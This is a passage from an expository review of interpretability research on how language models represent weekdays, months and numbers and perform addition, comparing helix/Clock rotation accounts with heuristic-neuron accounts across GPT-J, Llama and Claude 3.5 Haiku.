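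When the mean varied from 300 to 700, the activations followed a smooth curve. The team trained separate linear readouts for means of 300, 350, 400 and so on. Neighbouring readouts were similar, and the team could estimate the 350 readout from the 300 and 400 readouts without training it. As the paper points out, we would not expect readouts for cats, dogs, horses and raccoons to fit together like this, because there is no scale on which a horse lies between a dog and a raccoon.

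Steering along the curve from 300 towards 700 produced an intermediate belief, with a mean of 500 and a spread close to the original 100. Steering in a straight line also moved the mean to 500, but made the spread much too large. Ordinary lists of numbers can have a mean of 500, so it is a real intermediate value, whereas nothing in the tests on Llama put a day halfway between two adjacent weekdays. However, this steering was in the model's last layer, and the study covers only numerical data. Mapping early-layer sensitivity along the curve for the mean would give a fairer comparison with the weekdays.

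Wurgaft and colleagues trained a small network to predict video frames of a car rolling in a valley. Steering the network's activations along the curve that represents the car's position moved the car smoothly up the hill, while steering them in a straight line made it blur and then jump to the end position.

Points between separate states can also be meaningful if they represent the model's uncertainty about which state holds. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) built such a case by steering a language model along one of eight unrelated SAE directions while it wrote ordinary text. The eight directions were arranged in a fixed ring, and after each token the steering had a 5% chance of switching to a neighbouring direction. Jerpelea then trained a small transformer on the text alone.

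A linear readout from the small model partly recovered the probabilities that an ideal observer would give the eight states, with an $R^2$ of 0.49. These probabilities varied continuously, although the text always had exactly one state. The average activations for the eight states formed a ring in the right order, but part of this was an artefact. Just after a switch, the activation still contained traces of the previous state, which was always a neighbour, so the averages for neighbouring states were pulled together. When Jerpelea used only text from before the first switch, the ring vanished from the first two principal components. A weaker ring remained in other directions and explained 38% of the variance between the averages. The true order fitted better than any of the other 2,519 possible orders.

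So a ring of averages can form partly from leftover context, and the gaps in it can represent uncertainty even when the states are separate. In Llama, the sentences about uncertain flights are evidence that the gaps between weekdays don't represent uncertainty, at least for days that aren't neighbours.

### What seven states would mean for the heuristics account

Seven separate states would fit the heuristics account fairly well. A rule such as "if the day is Monday and the shift is two, favour Wednesday" takes a specific day as input and doesn't use intermediate positions, such as a point a third of the way from Monday to Tuesday. If later layers apply such rules with thresholds, their output should be stable near each day and change quickly between days, as happens in Llama.

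But superposition can explain the same steps. A model that computes with overlapping features has to remove interference without removing the features, so it should ignore small disturbances that don't match a feature. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, found signs of this in six models. They pushed early activations along directions for concepts such as gender and wealth until later layers responded strongly. By their fitted formula, an equal mixture of two such directions typically had to be pushed about 5% further than either direction alone. Random directions showed almost no such difference. The effect is small, but it means stable regions around the weekdays could come from a model removing interference between seven overlapping features.

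Separate states also don't rule out a single, simple algorithm. A model that added two days by rotating the ring would need correct results at only seven angles, because it would always start and finish on a day. Moving a noisy activation to the nearest day first would make the rotation more reliable.

The evidence is clearest against the idea that the weekday ring is a continuous quantity. Olah treated the whole circle as one feature because midnight on Tuesday might lie between Tuesday and Wednesday, but in Llama it lies almost exactly where Tuesday does. The ring can still pass Engels and colleagues' test for an irreducible feature, which doesn't require anything to lie between the days.

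## How models add numbers: rules in neurons or rotation of a helix

Two teams studied how language models add and reached conclusions that sound incompatible. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that models use a bag of heuristics. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) concluded in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that models place numbers on a helix and add by rotating it. Both teams tested Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, along with closely related versions of Llama 3.

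### The rules behind 226 − 68

Nikankin and colleagues gave the models bare arithmetic prompts that covered all four basic operations, with operands up to 300. They traced the circuit by activation patching between prompts that the model answered correctly, such as "226 − 68 =" and "21 + 17 =".

In Llama 3 8B, the first MLP layer adds information about each number. One of its neurons fires for numbers above 100, and another for numbers ending in 8. A few attention heads then copy the operands and the operator to the final "=" sign. From layer 16 onwards, the MLP layers write the answer there, and a linear probe can read it.

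When the team set everything outside this circuit to its average, the circuit's faithfulness was 0.96 across the four operations. This score compares the correct answer's logit with the highest logit for any token, so a circuit can score close to 1 on a problem it gets wrong if the wrong number's logit is only slightly higher. Multiplication was the hardest to isolate, requiring 20 attention heads compared with six for each of the other operations.

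Keeping faithfulness high required only about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%. Neuron 12,439 in layer 24 fires on subtraction problems whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of all the numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, it raises the logit of the correct answer, 158, but also those of 157 and 171. Suppose a second neuron raises the logits of numbers ending in 8, and a third raises those of numbers with a 5 in the tens place. Then 158 is the only number whose logit all three raise. The real model uses many more neurons.

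Other neurons follow stranger rules. One fires when the two operands are equal, and in subtraction it makes "0" a more likely answer. Another fires when the answer is divisible by 8. Neurons that respond to only one operand often don't make plausible answers more likely, and seem to supply information to later layers.

The researchers looked at plots of when each neuron fires and chose the categories of rule by eye: ranges, remainders, digit patterns, equal operands and, for division, small sets of answers. A program then assigned 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one rule. The program had many rules to choose from, which makes that figure less impressive. The remainder rules alone allowed 83 combinations of divisor and remainder, for either operand or for the answer.

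The test for a match was also stricter for some rules than for others. A neuron matched a rule covering $k$ problems if at least 60% of the neuron's $k$ strongest problems fit the rule. This is demanding for a rule that covers a tenth of all problems, but "the first operand is even" covers half of them, so even an unrelated neuron would score about 50%.

### Knocking out the rules

To test whether the rules matter, Nikankin and colleagues set all the neurons for one rule to zero. Accuracy on problems that fitted the rule fell by an average of 29 points, from 95%, and it fell by less on other problems. They say accuracy didn't fall further because some neurons fail to fire on problems their rule should cover, and because several kinds of rule support each answer.

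They therefore also listed, for each problem, the rules that ought to apply given the operands and the correct answer, and removed the neurons that best matched those rules. This did far more damage than removing the same number of neurons matched to rules that didn't apply. The effect was larger in Llama 3 70B than in GPT-J and Pythia.

The labels therefore predict which neurons a problem depends on. But the team had based the labels on which problems activate a neuron and, for many neurons, on which answers it promotes. Removing the neurons that promote 158 would lower the logit of 158 under almost any theory of how the model subtracts. So the knockouts show that the model relies on these neurons, but not whether their rules are unrelated, as the word "bag" suggests, or parts of one method.

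The rules also help to explain Llama's mistakes. The team compared 50 problems that Llama got right with 50 that it got wrong. On the problems it got wrong, the rules gave the correct answer slightly less support in total, even though there were more rules on average. The team had expected these problems to have fewer rules.

Pythia's developers published copies of the model from throughout its training, so the researchers could check whether the rules had replaced an earlier method. The team started at step 23,000 of 143,000, the earliest copy they examined that could do arithmetic reasonably well. The final rules appeared gradually. Neurons that kept the same rule to the end accounted for an average of 79% of the rules' total contribution at each stage. Removing 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage, so there was no sign of a second method that could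 take over.

### The number helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark began with how a model represents a number before it adds anything. They ran GPT-J on the numbers from 0 to 360 and looked for repeating patterns in its activations after the first layer. They found strong components with periods of 2, 5 and 10. The largest principal component also rose roughly in a straight line from 0 to 99. They combined the two findings in one formula for the activation of a number $a$:

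$$h_a = C\,B(a)^{\top}$$

$$B(a) = \left[a,\; \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{2},\; \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{2},\; \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{5},\; \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{5},\; \dots,\; \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{100},\; \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{100}\right]$$

The periods are 2, 5, 10 and 100, and $C$ is a fitted matrix that assigns each of the nine entries a direction in the activation. With one period, the points would lie on an ordinary helix, but here four circles share the same line. On the circle of period 10, the number 36 is at the same point as 6 and 96. The "circle" of period 2 has only two points, one for even numbers and one for odd, because $\cos \pi a$ is 1 or −1 and $\sin \pi a$ is always 0. Kantamneni and Tegmark included the period of 100 because it was strong in the data and people write numbers in base 10.

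*Convergent Evolution* shows that the peaks at 2, 5 and 10 prove little by themselves. Its experiments included a transformer and an LSTM (an older kind of network that processes text one token at a time) trained on the same data. The LSTM had the stronger peak at period 10, but a linear probe recovered a number's last digit from the LSTM's vectors no better than chance, because the vectors for numbers with the same last digit varied too much.

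Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore tested the helix by patching. They gave GPT-J a problem with the wrong first number, replaced that number's activation with the one the helix formula gives for the right number, and measured how much the logit of the correct answer rose. They compared this with patching in the whole original activation and with patching in only its first nine principal components. The table gives the result at the best layer.

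| Task | Whole activation | Nine principal components | Helix |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a + b$ | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 |
| $a - 23$ | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 |
| $a$ divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| $a \times 1.5$ | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 |
| Remainder of $a$ divided by 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| Solve $x - a = 0$ | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 |

For addition, the helix did better than the same number of principal components and came fairly close to the whole activation. The four circles without the line scored 6.83, so the line adds little. A polynomial with nine terms scored only 3.09. The helix still beat the principal components when the team fitted it to 80% of the numbers and tested it on the rest. It had no effect when they shuffled the order of the numbers before fitting. Removing the helix did about as much harm as removing the whole activation.

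These results are good evidence that GPT-J uses the helix as its input for addition. The helix did worse than the principal components on three of the other tasks, so it probably doesn't capture everything GPT-J represents about a number.

### Clock and Pizza

The idea that a network might add by rotating comes from much smaller models trained only on addition modulo some number $p$. A clock adds hours modulo 12, so 9 + 5 gives 2. Nanda and colleagues analysed one-layer transformers trained on this task and found that they placed the numbers on a few circles and added angles, as McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recount in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025). *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts this with a slide rule, which adds lengths along a line and does not naturally wrap around.

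The method later became known as the *Clock* algorithm. For a circle on which each step is an angle $w$, it works as follows:

1. It represents $a$ and $b$ by the sines and cosines of $wa$ and $wb$.
2. It combines them with the formulas for adding angles:

$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb$$

$$\sin w(a+b) = \sin wa \cos wb + \cos wa \sin wb$$

3. It gives each possible answer $c$ a logit proportional to $\cos w(a+b-c)$, which is largest when $c$ is the correct answer.

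With a single circle, the correct answer would score only slightly higher than the next best. For $p = 113$ and a step of $w = 2\pi/113$ per number, the correct answer would score 1 and the next best 0.998. The networks therefore add up the scores from several circles with different step sizes, so that numbers close together on one circle are far apart on another.

*The Clock and the Pizza (2023)* found that some networks use the same circles differently. Step 2 of the Clock multiplies pairs of numbers, which is awkward for a layer built from ReLU neurons. The *Pizza* algorithm instead averages the two points, which gives a point inside the circle:

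$$\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\; \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

On a clock face, the midpoint of 3 and 5 lies in the direction of 4, as does the midpoint of 2 and 6. Doubling that angle gives 8, the correct sum for both pairs. The midpoint of 9 and 11 lies in the direction of 10, opposite 4, and doubling its angle gives 20, which is also 8 on a clock. Midpoints on the same line through the centre therefore give the same answer, like pieces in a pair of opposite pizza slices.

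Finding the right pair of slices takes only absolute values, which two ReLU neurons can compute, since $|x| = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$. But the method has a weak spot. The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their average is the centre of the clock, which says nothing about their sum. According to *Grokking Can Be Steered (2026)*, the Pizza logit is the Clock logit multiplied by a factor that depends on the difference between the operands. For one circle that gives

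$$\left|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos w(a+b-c)$$

Of the two algorithms, only Pizza should therefore make a network less confident on some pairs of numbers than on others with the same sum. *Modular addition without black-boxes (2024)* points out that the work that discovered Pizza confirmed the doubling of angles only by checking the layer's output for every possible input, and did not explain how the neurons doubled them.

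McCracken and colleagues argue that Clock and Pizza networks carry out one more general method. In their simplified model, each neuron has a preferred value $s$ for the first number and $t$ for the second. Its input is

$$\cos w(a-s) + \cos w(b-t)$$

and it favours answers in proportion to $\cos w(c-s-t)$. So a neuron that fires when $a$ is near $s$ and $b$ is near $t$, on its own circle, favours answers near $s+t$. Each neuron gives a rough clue, and several circles together leave one answer.

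They compare this to the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets one identify a number from its remainders. For example, the only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. The number of circles the networks needed grew only with the logarithm of $p$. McCracken and colleagues found neurons close to this model in networks with one to four layers, so the differences between Clock and Pizza may matter less than the earlier work suggested.

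### How far the Clock explains GPT-J

Kantamneni and Tegmark think that language models use a version of the Clock for ordinary addition. In GPT-J, they identified these stages:

1. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for $a$ and $b$ to the last token.
2. The MLP blocks in layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for $a + b$.
3. The MLP blocks in layers 19 to 27 read the new helix and raise the logit of the answer.

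The best evidence is that describing $a + b$ as a new helix, using nine numbers, worked better in patching tests at some layers than 27 principal components did. The attention heads also had roughly the expected roles. Of the 20 most important, 11 carried the operands, five wrote the sum to the output, and four did some of both.

They then looked at individual neurons. About 1% of GPT-J's neurons, 4,587 in all, were enough to complete 80% of the problems. For each of these neurons, they fitted its input, before the non-linear step, with the formula

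$$N(a,b) = \sum_{t \,\in\, \{a,\; b,\; a+b\}} \Big[c_t\, t + \sum_{T} c_{T,t} \cos\tfrac{2\pi}{T}(t - d_{T,t})\Big]$$

where $T$ runs over the four periods. When they replaced the neurons' real inputs with these fits, the model kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real ones. Each neuron has 27 fitted constants, which is a short description of its behaviour on 10,000 problems.

However, the formula includes terms in $a + b$, so it can describe a neuron that reads the sum without explaining how the model computed it. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the model uses the formulas for adding angles, but say they could not isolate this computation, which is the step that distinguishes a rotation from other methods. Pizza would also produce points on the circles for $a + b$, and so would a look-up table whose entries wrote each answer in helix form. Kantamneni and Tegmark's results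 are evidence of the third grade for reading the helix, but only of the second grade for rotating it.

The evidence is also weaker in Llama 3.1 8B. Its operands fit the helix well, but the helix for $a + b$ had less effect at the last token than in the other two models. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that Llama's gated neurons are the reason, and think it probably uses a modified method. Nikankin and colleagues worked mainly on Llama, so each account is best supported in the model its team studied most closely.

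The two teams also tested different problems. Kantamneni and Tegmark used numbers below 100 and added a short instruction to the prompt, and GPT-J got 80.5% of the sums right. With bare prompts and numbers up to 300, it got 23% right. Its largest principal component jumps at 100, so it may represent three-digit numbers differently, and a method that works for two-digit numbers may not work for them.

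GPT-J may use circles instead of a line because of noise, as with Haiku's character count. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a straight line to GPT-J's representations of numbers and tried to add by adding positions along it. The line fitted almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ of 0.997, but this method got fewer than 20% of sums below 100 right, while GPT-J got more than 80%. A circle of period 2 puts neighbours such as 57 and 58 at opposite ends, which would make them harder to confuse.

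### Two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic's researchers reached a third description in 2025 by tracing attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku. For 36 + 59, they found two main parallel paths. In the path for approximate size, units for "about 36" and "about 60" activate a unit for sums near 92. In the path for the last digit, units for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a unit for that pair of digits, which activates one for sums ending in 5. Together, the two results give 95.

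The unit for "6 and 9" is an entry in a look-up table, and the researchers give a neat argument for why the model needs such entries. Suppose a unit's input is a sum of one term for each operand, $g(a) + h(b)$, and the unit fires when this is positive. Then

$$[g(1) + h(4)] + [g(2) + h(3)] = [g(1) + h(3)] + [g(2) + h(4)]$$

A unit that fires for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 makes the left side positive, so it must also fire for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. No such unit can detect "the sum is 5" in one step, so some units have to respond to particular combinations first. The gated neurons in Llama can partly avoid this limit because they multiply two readings.

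Interventions mostly supported the two paths. Suppressing the units for "ends in 6" disrupted the last-digit path but left the approximate size mostly intact. Haiku then answered 98, as expected if it had added 9 to 9 instead of 6 to 9. But suppressing the units for "ends in 9" gave 91, not the 92 expected from adding 6 to 6. The researchers warn against reading too much into such coincidences.

The table entry for 6 and 9 performs a narrow computation, but Haiku uses it in many kinds of text, not only in arithmetic problems. For example, it was active on a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year 1995. Haiku apparently added the volume number to the year before the journal was founded, which ends in 9. When the team replaced this entry with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

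The researchers describe Haiku as adding with several heuristics rather than one coherent program, in agreement with Nikankin and colleagues. They also say that its approximate and exact paths are essentially low- and high-precision versions of the Clock. Their use of transcoders may make the computation look more like a set of separate heuristics than it is. A transcoder has to represent each layer with units that are rarely active, so it would tend to divide even a smooth rotation into separate table entries. The researchers say that these units are not guaranteed to be the simplest way to divide the computation.

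### One neuron, two descriptions

In the simplest case, the two accounts describe the same thing. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found two parity neurons among 28 that Llama 3.1 8B uses for addition. One fires when an even and an odd number make an odd sum, and the other fires when two even numbers make an even sum. Anyone looking for heuristics would list these as two rules. But for whole numbers the sine terms of the period-2 circle are zero, and the Clock's formula becomes

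$$\cos \pi(a+b) = \cos \pi a \cos \pi b$$

Each cosine is 1 for an even number and −1 for an odd one. The equation therefore means that two even or two odd numbers have an even sum, while an even and an odd number have an odd sum. A neuron that implements this parity rule also uses the period-2 part of the helix.

Last digits take only slightly more work. Consider a neuron that adds up readings from three circles of the helix:

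$$\cos\tfrac{2\pi(a-6)}{10} + \cos\tfrac{2\pi(a-6)}{5} + \cos\tfrac{2\pi(a-6)}{2}$$

This sum equals 3 for every number that ends in 6 and is at most 0.5 for every other whole number. With a threshold of 1, the neuron fires only on numbers ending in 6, although its input is a sum of smooth waves. A neuron can detect a range in a similar way, because a cosine with period 100 that peaks at 50 is above 0.8 only from 40 to 60 for numbers below 100.

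Haiku's table entry also fits the model that McCracken and colleagues describe. In that model, a neuron with $s = 6$ and $t = 9$ on a circle of period 10 promotes answers near 15, which is the same point as 5. With a high enough threshold, the neuron becomes the rule "6 and 9 give 5". A complete table of such rules would carry out modular addition, so a collection of heuristics can also be an algorithm here.

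However, some of the rules do not fit the helix. Nikankin and colleagues kept remainder rules for divisors such as 3, 7 and 13, and say they dropped others because no neurons matched them. A helix with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100 does not directly represent whether a number is divisible by 7. Haiku also has units for sums that begin with particular digits, and its researchers say Fourier terms can't describe these units. Either the helix leaves out part of how models represent numbers, as its results on other tasks suggest, or some neurons matched rules only because the test was lenient.

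### Where the predictions differ

GPT-J's addition errors fit both accounts. More than 70% of its wrong answers are off by exactly 10. A failure to carry doesn't seem to explain this, because errors of −10 were no more common when the last digits added up to 10 or more. Kantamneni and Tegmark instead attribute it to the final step, in which the model reads the helix, because numbers 10 apart share the same point on three of the four circles. But a model with a last-digit table and a poor estimate of size would make the same errors.

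Removing a few parts should affect a Clock and a table of rules differently. A pure Clock has four products for each circle of period 5, 10 or 100 and one for period 2, or 13 in all, and removing any of them would cause errors across the whole range of sums. A last-digit table has 100 entries, so removing one would affect only one problem in a hundred. The knockouts in Llama fit a table better, since knocking out a rule's neurons reduced accuracy most on problems that fitted the rule. But GPT-J's neurons can't multiply directly, so a Clock in GPT-J would need many neurons to approximate each product, and each neuron might be active on only some problems.

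A better test, like the one suggested for the Othello rules, would check whether the rules belong to one family. If they do, a neuron that prefers operands $s$ and $t$ should favour answers given by $s + t$, and the preferred values should be spread evenly around each circle. A true bag of heuristics would have gaps, duplicates and rules that break the pattern. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the constants for each neuron separately, so their fits don't test this. Nikankin and colleagues found that the important neurons for any two operations overlapped by only 54% on average. This might reflect separate bags of heuristics, but a single family also predicts separate neurons, because a neuron that favours $s + t$ gives the wrong answer in subtraction.

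The accounts should differ most on problems unlike any in the training data. A rotation gives the right answer for any two numbers that the model places correctly on the helix, while a memorised rule covers only the cases learned in training. To test this, an experimenter would have to leave every problem that adds a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 out of the training data. Leaving out individual sums would not be enough, because the rule for 6 and 9 covers 100 problems with operands below 100 and could be learned from the others. With all of them left out, a model that rotates should still get these problems right, while a model with a learned table would have no entry for them. The helix experiment doesn't provide this test, because its held-out numbers were left out only when fitting the formula and were all in GPT-J's training data.

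The result might also depend on how the model splits numbers into tokens. *Convergent Evolution* trained small models on addition from scratch. When numbers spanned several tokens, the models had to compute each token of the answer as a sum modulo 1,000, and they learned circular representations. When each number was a single token, several strategies worked, and what the models learned depended on the training algorithm. Nikankin et al. and Kantamneni and Tegmark studied only single-token numbers, so either team might have found something different in a model from a different training run.

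## Whether the model uses the weekday and month circles to do calendar arithmetic

A model that arranges the months in a circle could find the month six months after August by rotating August's position half a turn to reach February, without first computing that 8 + 6 = 14 and that month 14 is February. Small networks trained on modular addition rotate numbers around circles in a similar way. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels and colleagues suspected that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B do something like this, and named the Clock and Pizza algorithms as candidates.

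Feucht and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B does calendar arithmetic by ordinary addition. When asked for the month six months after August, the model represents the months in a circle at the token "August", but then adds 6 and 8, gets 14, and converts 14 to February in later layers. It handles weekdays and the 24-hour clock the same way. The team compared all three kinds of question, using offsets of up to two full cycles, with plain sums such as "6+8=".

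### Finding a variable inside an activation

To find where Llama holds the starting month, the offset and the answer, the team used *distributed alignment search* (DAS), a method from *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023). Researchers guess which variables the model computes, and DAS looks for a part of the activation that behaves like one of them. For example, if some part of the activation holds the starting month, copying that part from the prompt "six months after October" into the prompt "two months after April" should make the model answer December, which is two months after October and is not the answer to either original prompt.

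Ordinary activation patching can miss such a variable if it is spread over several neurons. Geiger and colleagues give an example with two inputs, each 0 or 1, and two neurons:

$$h_1 = 0.94\,x_1 - 0.34\,x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34\,x_1 + 0.94\,x_2$$

The network answers "true" if $h_1 + h_2$ is above 1.8, which happens only when both inputs are 1. Suppose an experimenter runs it on (0, 1) but replaces $h_1$ with its value from (1, 1). If $h_1$ held the first input, the answer would change to "true". It stays "false" because the weights have rotated the inputs by 20 degrees, and the total is $0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54$. If the experimenter rotates the activations back before swapping, each coordinate equals one input, and swapping the first changes the answer to "true".

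DAS learns the rotation by gradient descent. In a language model it looks for $k$ perpendicular directions of length 1, the columns of a matrix $R$, and changes the original prompt's activation $h_o$ to

$$h = h_o + R\,(R^{\top}h_c - R^{\top}h_o)$$

where $h_c$ is the activation from the other prompt. This swaps the $k$ coordinates and leaves everything else alone. Training adjusts only $R$, to make the predicted answer as likely as possible, and the score is the share of new prompt pairs for which the model gives that answer.

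A subspace can score highly for a variable without representing it. Geiger and colleagues got a perfect score for a variable that recorded whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal", but then found that the subspace held the identities of the two words instead. Likewise, a subspace that scores highly for the answer to a calendar problem might hold only the month and the offset, before the model has added them.

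### The inputs meet at layer 18

Llama adds the offset to the starting month at the prompt's last token. The offset reaches that token at about layer 15 and the starting month by layer 18, where the MLP block combines them. The table gives the DAS scores just before and after that block.

| Task | Starting value, before | Offset, before | Answer, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
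| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Plain addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

After the block, the score for the starting month fell by about 80 points. If the answer subspace still held the month and the offset separately, swapping the month alone should have worked. The drop also shows that DAS doesn't find a working subspace everywhere it looks. Plain addition fits the pattern less well, because its two inputs were already hard to separate before the block.

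The team then looked for rings with a circular probe, which found the month's ring at the month's own token throughout the layers. At the last token, the probe could not reliably find a ring for the answer until layers 22 to 25, although the answer had begun to appear by layer 18.

This gap is weaker evidence against rotation than it seems, because the probe searched only the five largest principal components. Engels and colleagues had already found that PCA can miss the answer's ring. In Mistral's layer 25, the ring became clear only after they subtracted everything that the starting day and the offset could each predict separately. A ring at layer 18 might be hidden in the same way.

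### Fourteen before February

Patching activations between calendar questions and plain sums gives a better test. Totals of 3 and 15 are the same point on a circle of twelve months, because both mean March, but their representations should differ if the model has computed a number.

Feucht and colleagues copied activations from month questions into plain sums, within the answer subspaces of the two tasks. Copying from "six months after August" made Llama answer 14, whatever the sum in the prompt. When two questions had the same month as their answer but different totals, such as 3 and 15, Llama gave different numbers. Over 60% of the patches gave the expected total or that total plus 100, and none gave a month. For questions that Llama had originally got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", it gave the correct total 63% of the time. In those cases the model had added correctly but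 failed to convert the total into the right month, such as 30 into June.

Patching also worked in the other direction. When the team copied the result of 6 + 8 into a month question, Llama tended to answer February. For months, such patches succeeded about as often as Llama answers correctly without patching. The success rate was at least 40% for all three calendar tasks.

The weekday results are weaker support than the month results because the researchers chose how to number the days after seeing the results. When they patched from sums into weekday questions with Monday as 1, the numbers came out four too high, so they counted Monday as 5. In a later experiment they counted Saturday as 0 because that worked best. The two choices may be compatible, since Saturday is 10 if Monday is 5, and 10 and 0 are the same point on circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10. The researchers suggest that Llama's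 numbering is odd because weekdays have no standard numbers.

### Six plus eight on several circles

To see how Llama represents the total, the team trained linear probes on plain sums to read the sine and cosine of the total at different periods. The probes worked well for periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which matches the earlier work on number helices. The team then applied the probes to the calendar questions without retraining them, and found that the totals were also arranged in circles. These periods suit decimal numbers and don't correspond to the length of a week or year.

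Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain-language account by the same team, works through 6 + 8 for the first three periods. The next table adds two more periods and lists the totals that each circle alone leaves possible in the month questions, where the largest total is 36.

| Period | 6 becomes | 8 becomes | Sum | Totals still possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | All even numbers |
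| 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4, 9, 14, 19, 24, 29, 34 |
| 10 | 6 | 8 | 4 | 4, 14, 24, 34 |
| 20 | 6 | 8 | 14 | 14, 34 |
| 50 | 6 | 8 | 14 | 14 |

The circle of period 50 would be enough in principle, but neighbouring numbers on it are only 7.2 degrees apart, so the small circles help to tell 14 from 13 and 15. When the team removed just the two parity neurons, which work with period 2, probability moved from the right answer to its neighbours.

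The circles also explain the answers that were 100 too high. All six periods divide 100, so 14 and 114 are at the same point on every circle, and something else must represent the hundreds. The team suggests that Llama doesn't represent the hundreds in calendar questions because those totals never reach 100.

To test whether the circles affect the answer, the team steered the model along the probes' directions. For "four months after March", where the total is 7, they set every circle to the position for 6 and checked whether the answer changed from July to June. Averaged over prompts, this worked for months, weekdays, hours and plain sums, although the probes had been trained only on sums. But the team had to enlarge the circles to ten times their natural radius, and the effect varied a lot between prompts. For "seven months after January", the answer changed to match most of the targets,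 while for "three months after January" it hardly changed.

Goodfire calls the resulting story "compelling, but incomplete", which seems fair. The steering makes the circles ten times too large, giving an activation unlike anything Llama normally produces. It shows that these directions can control the answer, but not how much the model relies on them at their normal size. The patches between tasks don't have this problem because they copy values the model produced itself.

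### Twenty-eight neurons

Feucht and colleagues next looked for the neurons in layer 18 that write the total. For each neuron, they measured how much of its output vector lies in the answer subspace for plain addition. Using a cut-off they chose by eye, they found 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer. The same test for months, weekdays and hours gave smaller sets, and all but one of their neurons were among the 28.

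The table shows how accuracy changed when the team set neurons in this layer to zero. For the calendar tasks, it covers offsets of up to one cycle.

| Task | Intact model | Without the 28 | With only the 28 in layer 18 | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 81% | 37% | 78% | 8% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 41% | 90% | 14% |
| Hours | 93% | 51% | 81% | 4% |
| Plain addition | 95% | 24% | 86% | 0.5% |

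Some damage from removing the 28 neurons was to be expected, because the team chose neurons that write to directions known to control the answer. The third column is more informative because it shows that Llama can do without nearly all the other neurons in that layer. Most of the drop from 95% to 86% came from sums of two large numbers, so the cut-off probably excluded some neurons with long periods. Without the 28, accuracy was still 24%, well above guessing, so other parts of the model must contribute to addition. Removing the 28 also lowered accuracy on a differently worded question, about the month of a birthday, from 51% to 34%.

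The 28 neurons divide into groups by period. As the total rises, each neuron's activity goes up and down with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, and its output vector lies mostly in the plane of the circle with the same period. Several neurons together produce the result for a circle. For "four hours after 18:00", each of the six neurons with period 5 adds its own fixed arrow to the plane, scaled by the neuron's activity and reversed if that activity is negative. Their sum points roughly to 2, the remainder when 22 is divided by 5. The groups with periods 2, 10 and 20 do the same on their own circles, while the neurons with periods 50 and 100 are almost inactive on this prompt.

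In the hours task, 17 of the 28 gated neurons take one of their two readings mainly from the starting hour and the other mainly from the offset. In one of them, the gate opens when the hour is a multiple of 5, and the other reading responds when the offset is one more than a multiple of 5. Multiplying the two readings is a natural way to compute the products, such as $\cos wa \cos wb$, in the formulas for adding angles. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate that step in GPT-J. The match with the formulas is only suggestive, because the team did not fit the neurons to them and because the gate flattens most negative readings, which makes the products inexact.

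### What the month ring does

Engels and colleagues changed the model's answer by moving the starting day or month around its ring, and that result still stands. Later layers use the ring at that token to identify the day or month named in the question. Suppose the question is which month comes six months after August. If someone moves August to July's position on the ring, Llama adds 6 to 7, gets 13, and answers January. A model that rotated the ring instead of adding would give the same answer.

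The ring that appears late, at the last token, is also no longer evidence that the model uses a Clock for months. In Llama, it appears after the addition, when the model has begun to convert the total into a month. Llama therefore has one ring for the input and another for the answer, with ordinary addition between them. If the model rotates any circles to do that addition, they are the ones for numbers.

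*Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (Haim and McNamee, 2026) found a similar order in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Changing the starting month worked in roughly the first two-thirds of the layers, and changing the answer at the last token worked in the last third. The same held for weekdays and clock times. This extends the timing result to other models, but it doesn't rule out that they rotate the month circle, which could produce the same timing.

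Llama's mistakes depend on the prompt, which weakens them as evidence against rotation. Feucht and colleagues found that it answered all month questions correctly when the total was 12 or less, but only 55% when the answer wrapped past December. On a ring, passing December should make no difference. Larger offsets explain part of the gap, but even with offsets of 12 or less, the figures imply that only about two-thirds of the wrapped answers were right. Haim and McNamee used the wording from Engels and colleagues and compared only the model's scores for the twelve months. The same model then got 95% of 144 questions right, so it must have wrapped correctly about nine times in ten.

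### Rules or a general mechanism

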